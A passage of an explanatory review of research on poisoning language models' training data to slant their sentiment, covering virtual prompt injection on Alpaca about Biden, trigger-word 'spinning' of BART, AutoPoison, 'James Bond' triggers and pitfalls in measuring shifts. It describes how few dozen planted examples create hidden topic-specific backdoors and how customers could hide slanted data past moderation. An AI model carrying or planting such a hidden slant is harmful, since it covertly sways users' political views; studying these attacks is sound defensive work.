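# How a few biased training examples shift a language model's sentiment

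## What does it mean for training examples to steer a model's sentiment?

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) mixed a small set of one-sided examples into a language model's training data. The trained model often gave negative answers when users asked about Joe Biden, even though they had not asked for negativity. It handled general requests about as well as before.

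A language model is a computer program that generates text, and what it writes about a person, a company or a policy depends on the text it learned from. A *biased example* is a training example that takes one side on a subject, whether someone included it deliberately or by accident. Including such examples deliberately is called *data poisoning*. The *target topic* is the subject that the biased examples favor or oppose. These examples can change the model's answers on the target topic but have little or no effect on its answers on a *contrast topic*, a similar subject that the examples leave out. For example, if the target topic is one president, a contrast topic could be another president.

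### How one example changes a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, appends it and repeats. The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called *weights*, and training changes them.

For models of the GPT type, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, write the training objective as a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token of the training text given the tokens before it. Training pushes that sum up or, what comes to the same thing, pushes its negative, the *loss*, down:

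$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{i-k},\dots,x_{i-1};\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is a token, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights.

Take an invented example. The training text reads "The mayor's housing plan was a failure", and after the first six words the model gives "failure" a probability of 0.05 and "success" 0.20. The loss on that last word is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The training program works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower this number (the *gradient*) and takes a small step that way:

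$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\text{loss}$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The step pushes the model's raw score for "failure" up in proportion to 1 − 0.05, and the score for "success" down in proportion to 0.20. If "failure" ends up at 0.06, the loss has dropped to about 2.8. Nothing in this procedure refers to tone. The model gets slightly better at predicting a hostile sentence, and hostility comes along with the words.

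Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset, and it is called *instruction tuning* when the data are requests paired with answers. Alpaca, the model that Yan and colleagues tampered with, was trained on 52,000 such pairs. A fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the pretraining text, but the model is trained on it last, and usually more than once (three times for Alpaca).

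In *preference training*, the model produces answers, people or a reward model (a second model that imitates people's ratings) score them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. Slant can then enter through the ratings as well as the text.

### Why the change can stay on one topic

All topics share the same weights, so it is not obvious that a model could turn against one mayor and leave everything else alone. A rough calculation helps. After one small step on text A, the loss on some other text B changes by approximately

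$$-\eta\;\nabla\text{loss}_A \cdot \nabla\text{loss}_B$$

If texts A and B draw on the same internal features, such as those for a particular name or type of question, their gradients point in similar directions, and learning A also shifts B. If they have little in common, the product of their gradients is close to zero, and learning A barely changes B. Training on a hostile answer about the mayor's housing plan should therefore have a large effect on an answer about the mayor's schools policy and almost no effect on a bread recipe.

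Answers about a neighbouring mayor lie somewhere in between. The thousands of ordinary examples in the rest of the dataset keep pulling the model back to its normal tone, and the model can fit both these and the hostile examples by making its tone depend on the name. This gives a reason to expect selectivity but doesn't prove it, because the formula only holds for a single small step and real training takes thousands.

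A second reason, central to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's argument, is that a request to summarise an article or discuss a health-care plan has many acceptable answers, some warmer than others. A model can shift from one acceptable answer to another without making an error that an accuracy test would detect. It can't do this when only one answer is correct, as in labelling the parts of speech in a sentence.

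### Two ways to count the biased examples

A small number of biased examples can be a large share of the examples about a topic. Suppose a fine-tuning set holds 50,000 examples, 100 of them about the mayor, and 80 of those are hostile. The *whole-data share* of biased examples is 80 out of 50,000, or 0.16%, while the *on-topic share* is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Replacing 900 unrelated examples with 900 balanced ones about the mayor leaves the whole-data share at 0.16% but lowers the on-topic share to 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.

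Papers on data poisoning usually report the whole-data share, under the name *poisoning rate*, and it makes the quantities look tiny. If examples on other subjects hardly touch the model's answers about the mayor, the on-topic share ought to tell us more. Alpaca's original data contained only seven instructions that mentioned Biden, so even a few dozen planted ones made up most of what the model saw about him during fine-tuning. (Neither figure counts the pretraining text, where he presumably appears very often.)

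### Sentiment, attitude and factual belief

*Sentiment* is the tone of a text towards its subject, and a reader can judge it from a single answer. An *attitude* is a stance that shows across many questions, including ones that do not ask for an opinion. A model with a hostile attitude to a mayor would also choose unflattering episodes for a short biography and rank the mayor low in a list of local leaders. A *factual belief* is a claim that the model reliably states as true, such as that the mayor took bribes. Here, "attitude" and "belief" refer only to patterns in the model's output, whether or not it has an inner life.

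Tone, framing and factual accuracy can vary separately. One of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered models, set to be positive, summarised a news story with the words "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park", which changed the tone but not the event. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which GPT-4o's summaries of historical events were factually accurate but framed the events in a politically liberal way. A model could also repeat a false and damaging claim in a neutral tone.

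A rise in negative answers about one person is evidence about sentiment, but researchers need a wider set of questions to show an attitude. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave their chatbots the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. The neutral chatbot declined to take a stance on 76% of the items, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

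### How biased examples get in

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) separates three routes by which biased examples can get into training data, and the differences matter for anyone trying to keep them out.

A customer can introduce biased examples through fine-tuning. Companies such as OpenAI let customers upload examples and receive their own version of a model. A customer who wants harmful behaviour can hide a few harmful examples among many innocent ones to get past the provider's moderation. Bowen and colleagues had dangerous requests in mind, but a customer could hide political slant in the same way. The people who later use the product do not know what the customer put in the data.

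A developer can collect a skewed sample by accident. Bowen and colleagues imagine a company that wants a model to edit news articles. It asks for training articles from across the political spectrum but, on some issues, receives mostly one side. The researchers imitated this with simulated hostile answers about Biden. In the company's case, every article may be genuine and accurate, so a check that looks at one example at a time is unlikely to reveal that the proportions are wrong.

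An outsider can plant text where developers will scrape it. This requires a rough idea of how they gather web pages and no access to their systems, but the planted pages are diluted by everything else on the web. Yan and colleagues describe two ways an outsider could target fine-tuning instead. The outsider could release a poisoned dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or take paid work as a data annotator. They add that the developer could also bias the model deliberately. A company that wanted a slanted product could put a hidden instruction in front of every user's question, but users sometimes extract such instructions. If the company trained the slant into the model's weights, there would be no instruction to extract.

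### Where the idea came from

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced the idea of a model that "spins", or slants, its output whenever a chosen name appears in the input. Earlier *backdoors* (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off) made models give wrong labels or fixed strings of text. They wanted the slanted output to stay fluent, relevant and roughly accurate.

They did this mainly by changing the training procedure. They took BART, a summarisation model with 140 million weights, and added a sentiment classifier that scored its output during training. Because the classifier needs words and BART produces probabilities, they gave the classifier probability-weighted blends of words, which they call pseudo-words. This allowed them to use the classifier's loss to update BART's weights. The full loss had four terms, which trained BART to summarise ordinary articles well, write positive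 summaries when the trigger word appears, keep those summaries accurate, and avoid positive spin when the trigger is absent.

The original model's summaries of BBC news articles were positive 41.2% of the time. The altered model's summaries were positive 65.3% of the time when the article contained the trigger and 40.3% when it didn't. Its score for word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 41.7 to 40.2 on articles with the trigger. Invented names worked about as well as famous ones as triggers.

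In other cases, the effect was less confined to the trigger. On a dataset of patents, the share of positive summaries *without* the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, probably because the fourth part of the loss rewarded the opposite sentiment too strongly. A model with "Twitter" as its trigger also reacted unusually strongly to "Facebook".

None of this required a small number of examples, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov doubted that poisoning the data alone was a practical way to start. They reasoned that an attacker would need many slanted summaries of articles about the target, and that people would have to write them, because automatic slanted writing was what the attack was meant to achieve. To avoid this problem in their own poisoning test, they generated 79,960 summaries with a model they had already altered. They added these to 204,045 clean summaries, so the generated ones made up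 28% of the dataset. A new model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger appeared.

That obstacle was gone by 2023. Yan and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's models to write the slanted answers and did not change the training procedure.

### Do slanted models move the people who use them?

A shift in a chatbot's sentiment matters more if it influences the people who use it. Fisher and colleagues tested for this influence with 299 American Democrats and Republicans, each of whom talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which. In one task, participants acted as a city mayor dividing leftover funds. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the funds by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised education's share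 by 5.0 points and cut that of public safety by 6.6.

In a second task, people gave opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, and again tended to move towards the chatbot's side, though not in every combination. About 54% of those with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. Recognising it made no significant difference, but the researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

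The slant in that experiment came from prompt instructions that told the chatbot which side to take on each topic, not from training. Users see only the text, so the origin of a slant should not matter much to them. A slant from training may be weaker, though, and that difference should matter.

Shu and colleagues come closer to that case. They had 1,912 people read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for ethnic studies, either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was not told to slant its summaries, its readers' views averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, against 3.47 for Wikipedia readers. The difference was small (0.14 standard deviations) and was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Wikipedia also has its own framing, so it isn't a neutral baseline. When the researchers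 asked GPT-4o for a liberal framing, the average rose to 3.67, so the unprompted slant had about half the effect of the deliberate one.

Biased text may shift people's attitudes even when they don't read a whole argument. In the two experiments of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about contested questions while an assistant suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. Their stated attitudes afterwards moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured. The questions included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The Transmitter reports that warning people beforehand did not prevent the shift and debriefing them afterwards did not undo it.

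A more specific warning does seem to work. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive to people who had read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The warning gave them a reason to discount what the model said. People using a model with a hidden slant get no such warning, and if the slant was accidental, the developer may not know about it either.

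## How far can a few dozen one-sided examples move a model's view of one topic?

Yan and colleagues measured how much slanted text it takes to turn Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model, for or against three topics: Joe Biden, OpenAI, and abortion. Most of their results are for the version with 7 billion weights. For each topic, they replaced a random 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples (1%) with examples about the topic. The new examples paired ordinary requests, such as one to analyse Biden's health-care plan, with short, fluent answers that were somewhat more negative than usual (or more positive, in separate runs). No example mentioned the slant. Yan and colleagues call the effect *virtual prompt injection* because the trained model behaves as if the user had added a sentence such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively" to the request.

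They then gave the models 200 new requests per topic, worded differently from the training requests. ChatGPT was the *LLM judge*, a language model that rates another model's answers. It scored each answer's sentiment towards the topic from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative. The percentage of negative answers is the *negative-response rate*.

### What 520 examples did

| Model | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
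|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Alpaca with 520 unslanted examples on the topic | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Alpaca with 520 slanted examples on the topic | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary Alpaca, told to be more negative | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| text-davinci-003, told to be more negative | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

Unslanted examples about Biden did not shift Alpaca's sentiment toward him. Slanted examples made the model far more negative than a direct instruction to be negative did, probably because a model of its size follows such instructions poorly.

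The other rows are best read against the bottom one, which shows text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote the slanted answers. When Yan and colleagues told it to be subtly more negative about Biden, only 44.0% of its answers to the test requests came out negative. If the answers it wrote for training were similar, fewer than half of the 520 "negative" examples about Biden would have counted as negative. Alpaca, at 44.5%, had picked up nearly all the slant in its examples.

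The slant was often mild. On gun violence, ordinary Alpaca's answer described Biden as a strong supporter of prevention and listed his policies, and it scored +4. The slanted model's answer listed several of the same policies but added that many critics thought they did not go far enough, and it scored −2. On the foreign-policy challenges facing his administration, the slanted model's answer was a neutral list.

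On 218 general requests covering 29 skills, GPT-4 rated the quality of ordinary Alpaca's answers at 5.1 out of 10 and the slanted Biden model's at 5.0. On requests about Biden, ordinary Alpaca scored 7.3 and the slanted model 5.3. The score of text-davinci-003 fell by about as much, from 7.8 to 5.7, when it was told to be negative, so GPT-4 was probably marking answers down for the slant itself. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and thought people would struggle to identify the bias without consulting other sources.

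### From 26 examples to 1,040

Twenty-six slanted examples, or 0.05% of the data, raised the negative-response rate for Biden from 0% to 26%. The rate was about 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 520, and doubling the number to 1,040 did not raise it further. On average, each of the first 26 examples raised the rate by about one percentage point, each of the next 26 by about half a point, and each of the 468 after that by about a hundredth of a point.

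Even that last gain may not be real, because a rate of 44.5% measured on 200 test requests has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Yan and colleagues say the curve levels off at 1%, but an appendix to their paper gives the same 44.5% for 260 examples, so it may already be flat at 0.5%.

They attribute the plateau to test requests for which a negative answer would be a bad one. Some ask for a plain fact, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, and others ask for his key achievements. The plateau is probably also partly due to the mildness of the training examples, since adding more mildly slanted examples would not make the slant stronger.

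The slanted share of the Biden examples cannot explain the rise from 26% to 44.5%. Alpaca's original data had seven Biden examples, so 26 slanted ones already made up about 79% of the examples about him, and 520 made up about 99%. The number of examples still matters when nearly all of them lean one way, at least for the first few dozen.

In the same appendix, Yan and colleagues directly test the effect of the on-topic share by keeping the slanted examples at 260 and mixing in balanced examples about Biden. The shares in the middle column are calculated from their counts, including the original seven.

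| Balanced examples added | Slanted share of all Biden examples | Negative-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 65% | 29.0% |
| 260 | 49% | 21.5% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% |

Slanted examples make up 0.5% of the whole dataset in every row, yet the negative-response rate falls by more than two thirds, roughly in proportion to their share of the on-topic examples. A developer could not have predicted this from the 0.5% figure alone. But when balanced examples outnumbered slanted ones two to one, 13% of the answers were still negative, compared with none for ordinary Alpaca.

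Dilution also shows up in an experiment unrelated to sentiment. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to insert a pointless line into the Python programs it wrote. With 520 examples, the line appeared in 39.6% of its programs, but the effect only began at around 260 examples, ten times as many as it took to shift sentiment about Biden. One reason may be that Alpaca's data already contained 131 ordinary Python examples. Removing them raised the share of programs with the line from 17.1% to 29.3% when 260 altered examples were used. The researchers also point out that the line was unrelated to the request, which makes it harder to learn than a change of tone.

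### Making a model more positive

Alpaca was already so positive about Biden and OpenAI that slanted examples could not add much. Positive answers rose from 82.5% to 93.0% for Biden and from 82.0% to 97.0% for OpenAI. On abortion, they rose from 35.5% to 73.0%.

That increase of 37.5 points fits poorly with Yan and colleagues' view that abortion was the hardest topic to steer. They based this on the negative runs, where abortion moved by only 22 points, and suggested that long-debated subjects are harder to steer because the pretraining text contains so much about them. But text-davinci-003 also reached only 34.0% on abortion when instructed to be negative, compared with 83.5% when instructed to be positive, so the negative examples may simply have been weak.

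### How much spread to similar topics

For each target topic, Yan and colleagues tested nine contrast topics. After the negative training on Biden, the negative-response rate rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. The rates for the other seven people, including Elon Musk and Isaac Newton, changed by no more than 1.4 points. Changes this small are within the noise expected from about 200 answers.

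Ordinary Alpaca gave no negative answers about Biden, but more than a third of its answers about Trump were negative. After training on the slanted examples, the model was negative about Biden slightly more often than ordinary Alpaca was about Trump.

Spread to other subjects was easier to see when OpenAI was the target. The rate for DeepMind, another AI company, rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. The rates for six of the other eight companies rose slightly, and none fell. Any one of these changes could be chance, but together they suggest a small spillover. When abortion was the target, the rate for euthanasia rose by 2.9 points and the rate for capital punishment fell by 2.5.

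These tests count negative answers about named people, companies and issues, so they would miss a change in a model's general political stance. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) is about such changes, in which fine-tuning on one political topic also shifts the model's stance on others.

### Slanted answers to unrelated questions

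Slanted answers work much less well if the questions are unrelated to the target topic. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoPoison, which used such unrelated questions. It paired randomly chosen requests with answers that either mentioned a brand or politely refused to help, and was intended to change the model's behaviour on every subject.

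The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models, on 52,000 examples, altering between 1% and 10% of them. The models began to bring up McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. One suggested a McDonald's-themed dinner party, and another put the chain at the top of a list of famous Swedish companies. The larger models mentioned the brand more often. Llama 2, the most recent model they tried, was more resistant than two older models of similar size when at most 5% of the data was altered.

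Yan and colleagues adapted AutoPoison's method to test sentiment, which the AutoPoison paper had not done. They paired 520 random requests from Alpaca's data with answers that text-davinci-003 had written under the same instruction to be subtly more negative about the target where appropriate. The table compares the resulting negative-response rates.

| 520 altered examples | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
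|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers to random requests (AutoPoison) | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Slanted answers to requests about the topic | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |

A request for a bread recipe gives no natural reason to mention Biden, so most of the 520 answers to random requests were probably normal and gave the model few examples of how to write about him. Every request about Biden called for an answer about him. This also fits the gradient argument that an example mostly changes the model's answers to similar requests. The random requests still had some effect, presumably because text-davinci-003 sometimes mentioned the target where it was irrelevant.

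### The "James Bond" experiment

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) linked a name to a sentiment in a simpler task, where the model only chooses a label for a text. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Five datasets were for classifying texts, such as film reviews, as positive or negative, and five were for judging whether comments were toxic or offensive. Between 20 and 400 of the examples contained the name "James Bond" and had the favourable label ("positive" or "not toxic").

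The researchers tested the model on thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data. They inserted "James Bond" into texts with a negative label and counted how often the model gave the favourable label instead. In one version of the experiment, the training texts containing the name were hostile but wrongly labelled favourable. In the other, they were favourable and correctly labelled.

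| Training examples with "James Bond" | Wrong favourable labels in the test |
|---|---|
| 100 with wrong labels | 92.8% |
| 100 with correct labels | 55.6% |
| 200 with correct labels | 71.6% |
| 400 with correct labels | 77.6% |

With correct labels, producing the effect took at least 100 examples. Wrong labels had a stronger effect because they forced the model to learn that the name outweighs everything else in a hostile text. Correctly labelled examples more closely resemble an accidental skew, since each would pass inspection on its own.

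The phrase could carry a sentiment of its own. Wan and colleagues got a model to treat "this talentless actor" as a sign of a favourable text. They also made "James Bond" a negative signal, with an error rate of 81%. Accuracy on ordinary texts was unaffected throughout.

These percentages are not comparable with Yan and colleagues' because both the training and the outcome differ. One hundred examples among about 5,000 is roughly 2% of all the training data, forty times the share that shifted Alpaca on Biden, and the training ran for ten passes over the data, compared with three for Alpaca. A model that labels an abusive comment harmless because it contains "James Bond" has learned to connect a name with a label, but it might still describe James Bond neutrally.

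### Does a larger model resist?

Wan and colleagues compared models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the 3-billion model made the intended error close to 100% of the time, more than twice as often as the smallest model, and the 11-billion model did about the same as the 3-billion one. With correctly labelled examples, the error rate was 24.8% for the smallest model and 55.6% for the 3-billion one.

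The trend reversed in a separate experiment, in which the trigger phrase made the model produce nonsense. The phrase lowered the smallest model's average score on unfamiliar tasks by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. Larger models may be quicker to learn a meaningful association and better at ignoring a senseless one. Yan and colleagues' results on code are consistent with this, since the 13-billion-weight Alpaca was less likely than the 7-billion-weight one to insert the pointless line.

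The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Alpaca models hardly differed on negative sentiment. This comparison doesn't reliably show the effect of size, because the larger model was trained for five passes over the data with a smaller learning rate, and both models may have been at the plateau.

To go larger, Yan and colleagues used *LoRA*, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With 1% slanted examples, the negative-response rates were:

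| Weights | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.0% | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 35.5% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 39.0% | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 40.5% | 72.5% | 28.0% |

The increase for Biden is small enough to be noise, but all three topics end higher than they start, so a ninefold increase in size at least gave no protection.

### Tests on newer models

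All of these models are old. Yan and colleagues' most capable one was GPT-3.5, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023. With the slanted data, 29% of its responses about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% without it, so the effect was at least not limited to Alpaca.

Few later papers address the subject. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found only four that used instruction tuning to tie a model's behaviour to a concept, such as a person or an issue.

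In a more recent experiment, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025, *Propaganda AI*) used LoRA to train four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on 100 questions with negative answers about an unnamed, well-known public figure and 100 questions with balanced answers on unrelated subjects. They then asked 100 questions about the figure, on topics such as career, music and fashion. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentiment of each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as negative.

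| Model | Negative answers about the figure | Average rating, figure | Average rating, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (version 0.3) | 88% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 73% | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The slant was blunter than in the Alpaca experiments. About 92% of the answers began negatively, and many used phrases such as "supposedly influential" or brought up old controversies unrelated to the question. On other subjects, the models' answers shifted by no more than 2 percentage points.

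Min and colleagues show that newer models of this size can still pick up a strong slant from 100 examples. But those examples were half of all the fine-tuning data, whereas Yan and colleagues' 26 slanted examples were one in 2,000, so the result does not show that 100 would be enough in a realistic dataset. The choice of person may also have contributed. Before this training, Llama 3.1 already answered one of the researchers' questions about the same figure in consistently negative terms. The figure's reputation cannot account for the whole effect, though, because Min and colleagues report that the shift did not appear in the untrained models or in models trained on scrambled versions of the data.

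*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces the slant during pretraining and compares rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. It compares the probabilities a model gives to the same sentence with each company's name, so it measures a preference between the two rather than the tone of a written answer.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on that questionnaire, but that the political content of the training data made no particular difference. The study covered only a few models, and its result is compatible with the experiments on Biden, because a model could become much harsher about one politician without changing its position on either of the questionnaire's axes.

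## How is a shift in sentiment measured, and how can the measurement mislead?

Most studies of biased training examples use roughly the same procedure. They ask a model questions before and after training, rate the answers and compare the ratings. The result depends on who wrote the questions, what rated the answers and which models the researchers compared. A poor choice of any of these can hide a real shift or show one that didn't happen.

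### The standard procedure

Researchers need to test the model on questions about the target topic that it did not see in training, because a model can repeat a training answer without having learned anything general. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write both the training requests and the test requests, which risked near-duplicates, so they accepted a test request only if its ROUGE score against every training request was below 0.6. ROUGE measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Bowen and colleagues had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Biden and held back 50 for the test. In each study, a single model wrote all the questions, so the test questions probably resemble the training questions more than real users' questions would.

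The researchers then compare the answers with those of the model before training. The trained model's score alone is little evidence of a shift, because a model's sentiment before training varies widely by topic. For example, 52.2% of ordinary Alpaca's answers about censorship were negative, compared with 2.0% of its answers about vaccinations.

Further training can change a model even when the data contain no slant, so a good study also trains a control model. Bowen and colleagues trained their control on 5,000 book passages and no examples about Biden. This isolates the effect of fine-tuning itself, but not the effect of extra text about Biden. Yan and colleagues trained a control on unslanted examples, which accounts for that second effect. Researchers cannot always train such controls for commercial models. In the sentiment experiment, OpenAI's moderation system blocked Bowen and colleagues'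 control run for GPT-4o but allowed the runs with slanted data.

Contrast topics show whether the shift has spread beyond the target. Yan and colleagues picked theirs by hand, then measured how close each was to the target using numerical representations of meaning from an OpenAI model. With Joe Biden as the target, Kamala Harris scored 90% for similarity and Isaac Newton 77%. The closer topics tended to shift slightly more, so a list of only distant topics like Newton would make almost any slant look narrow.

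A general quality test, such as Yan and colleagues' 218 mixed requests, can show that training has damaged the model. It detects slant poorly because few of the requests, if any, will concern the target topic. None of these steps shows whether the model's responses are more slanted than its training examples, because that requires rating the examples as well.

### Classifiers and LLM judges

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly used *sentiment classifiers*, programs that label a text as positive or negative. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used three: a commercial service from Google; BERT, a Google language model, fine-tuned on labelled sentences; and a program that calculated the share of a text's opinion words that were positive.

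The word counter classified only 69.6% of a standard test set correctly, compared with 92.7% for BERT. Huang and colleagues included it because its list of opinion words contains no names, while a trained classifier may have learned to associate certain names or groups with negativity. Earlier work had found race and gender bias across more than 200 sentiment systems. On 100 generated sentences, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.79 for BERT, 0.75 for Google's service and 0.67 for the word counter. If all three methods show the same shift, it is unlikely to be caused by a quirk of one classifier.

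Classifiers usually rate the tone of a whole text, which may differ from its tone towards the target. "The mayor rescued the city from a disastrous flood" praises the mayor but contains the strongly negative word "disastrous". An LLM judge can handle this better because its instructions can name the target, as Yan and colleagues' instructions did.

The exact instructions matter. Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for three ratings from 1 to 5: how favourable an answer was to Biden, how specific it was and how persuasive it was. They combined them as

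$$(\text{favourable} - 3) \times (\text{specific} + \text{persuasive})$$

and rescaled the result so that +1 was maximally hostile to Biden and −1 maximally supportive. Take an answer rated 2 on all three questions. The formula gives −1 × 4 = −4, or 0.2 in the direction of hostility. If training makes the answer more detailed and convincing, so that it gets 5 for both of those qualities, the result is −10, or 0.5. The score has more than doubled although the answer is no less favourable to Biden than before. That may be a reasonable measure of potential harm, but it is not a measure of sentiment alone.

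Whether a judge sees one text or two can also change the result. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three language models rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African-American English. The models rated the African-American English version worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap was larger when they saw the two tweets together. The effect was not consistent across the versions of Llama tested. Still, a shift measured by rating answers separately may not be comparable to one measured by asking a judge which of two answers is more negative.

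### Changing only the name

Answers about Biden and Harris are hard to compare if the questions differ. A *counterfactual prompt* solves this by changing only the name. Two-language audits similarly change only the language of the question. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening "My friend is a baker, and we..." and the same opening with "an accountant" instead. They generated 1,000 continuations of each and scored them from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The continuations about bakers were more positive.

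To measure the gap, they could have picked a threshold, such as 0.5, and compared how many continuations scored above it. But the answer would then depend on the threshold. They averaged over all thresholds instead:

$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\big|P(S > \tau) - P(\tilde{S} > \tau)\big|$$

Here $S$ is the sentiment score of a continuation with the original word, $\tilde{S}$ is the score after the swap, and $\tau$ is a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This measure, the Wasserstein-1 distance, was 0.13 for the baker and the accountant, which means the shares of continuations scoring above a random threshold differed by 13 percentage points on average.

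The distance can't be negative, so it doesn't show which name fared worse. It is also above zero for almost any two finite samples, even when both contain answers about the same person, so a study with few answers needs to subtract this background level. Huang and colleagues used ten sentence openings for each type of swap and acknowledged that such templates lack context and cannot be comprehensive.

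Swapping names can also make a legitimate difference look like bias. Two politicians have different records, so accurate answers may be less flattering to one than to the other. The effect of training is better measured by how much the gap between the names changes, because this excludes any difference that existed before training. After Yan and colleagues' negative training, the gap in negative-response rate between Biden and Harris widened by 43 points.

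### The dispute over political questionnaires

Many researchers have given language models the Political Compass Test to detect a general political stance. The test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent chooses one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives the respondent's position on the economic and social axes.

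In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had used this test on language models, ten of which had instructed the model to choose one of the four answers. The researchers gave the test to ten models without that instruction. Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr, a small open model, never made a valid choice, and the most compliant model made one for only 75.8% of the propositions. Of 100 invalid answers sampled, 63 presented arguments for both sides. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when pressed to, it is hard to justify conclusions about the model from the side it took.

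Some prompts only demanded an answer, while others added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The GPT-4 models still made almost no valid choices. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain demands but not when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Two studies that force an answer in different ways may therefore get different results from the same model.

The most worrying finding for anyone measuring a shift is that a small change in wording can change a model's score. The researchers rephrased the question in ten ways that should not have mattered, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5's score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. That is further than the distance between where the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions,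 and Mistral did so on 14. The models' answers changed again in an open-ended setting.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which relies on the test, acknowledges that a fixed choice does not capture open-ended reasoning, but defends the test as a consistent and practical way to compare models on a large scale. It cites a 2024 study by Rozado, in which models leaned in the same direction on a variety of questionnaires.

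Röttger and colleagues' own data partly support this defence. Both models they tested with rephrased questions stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, so the test may be good enough to establish a broad lean. It is much weaker evidence of a small shift after training, because rephrasing the questions could produce a shift of the same size. Agreement between questionnaires also doesn't show that a model would take the same side in an essay.

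A before-and-after comparison is less likely to mislead if it uses identical wording for both models and repeats the test with several wordings. Röttger and colleagues recommend such robustness checks, and also tests that resemble how people use a model. They advise researchers to make claims about a particular use, not about a model's values in general.

### Open-ended writing

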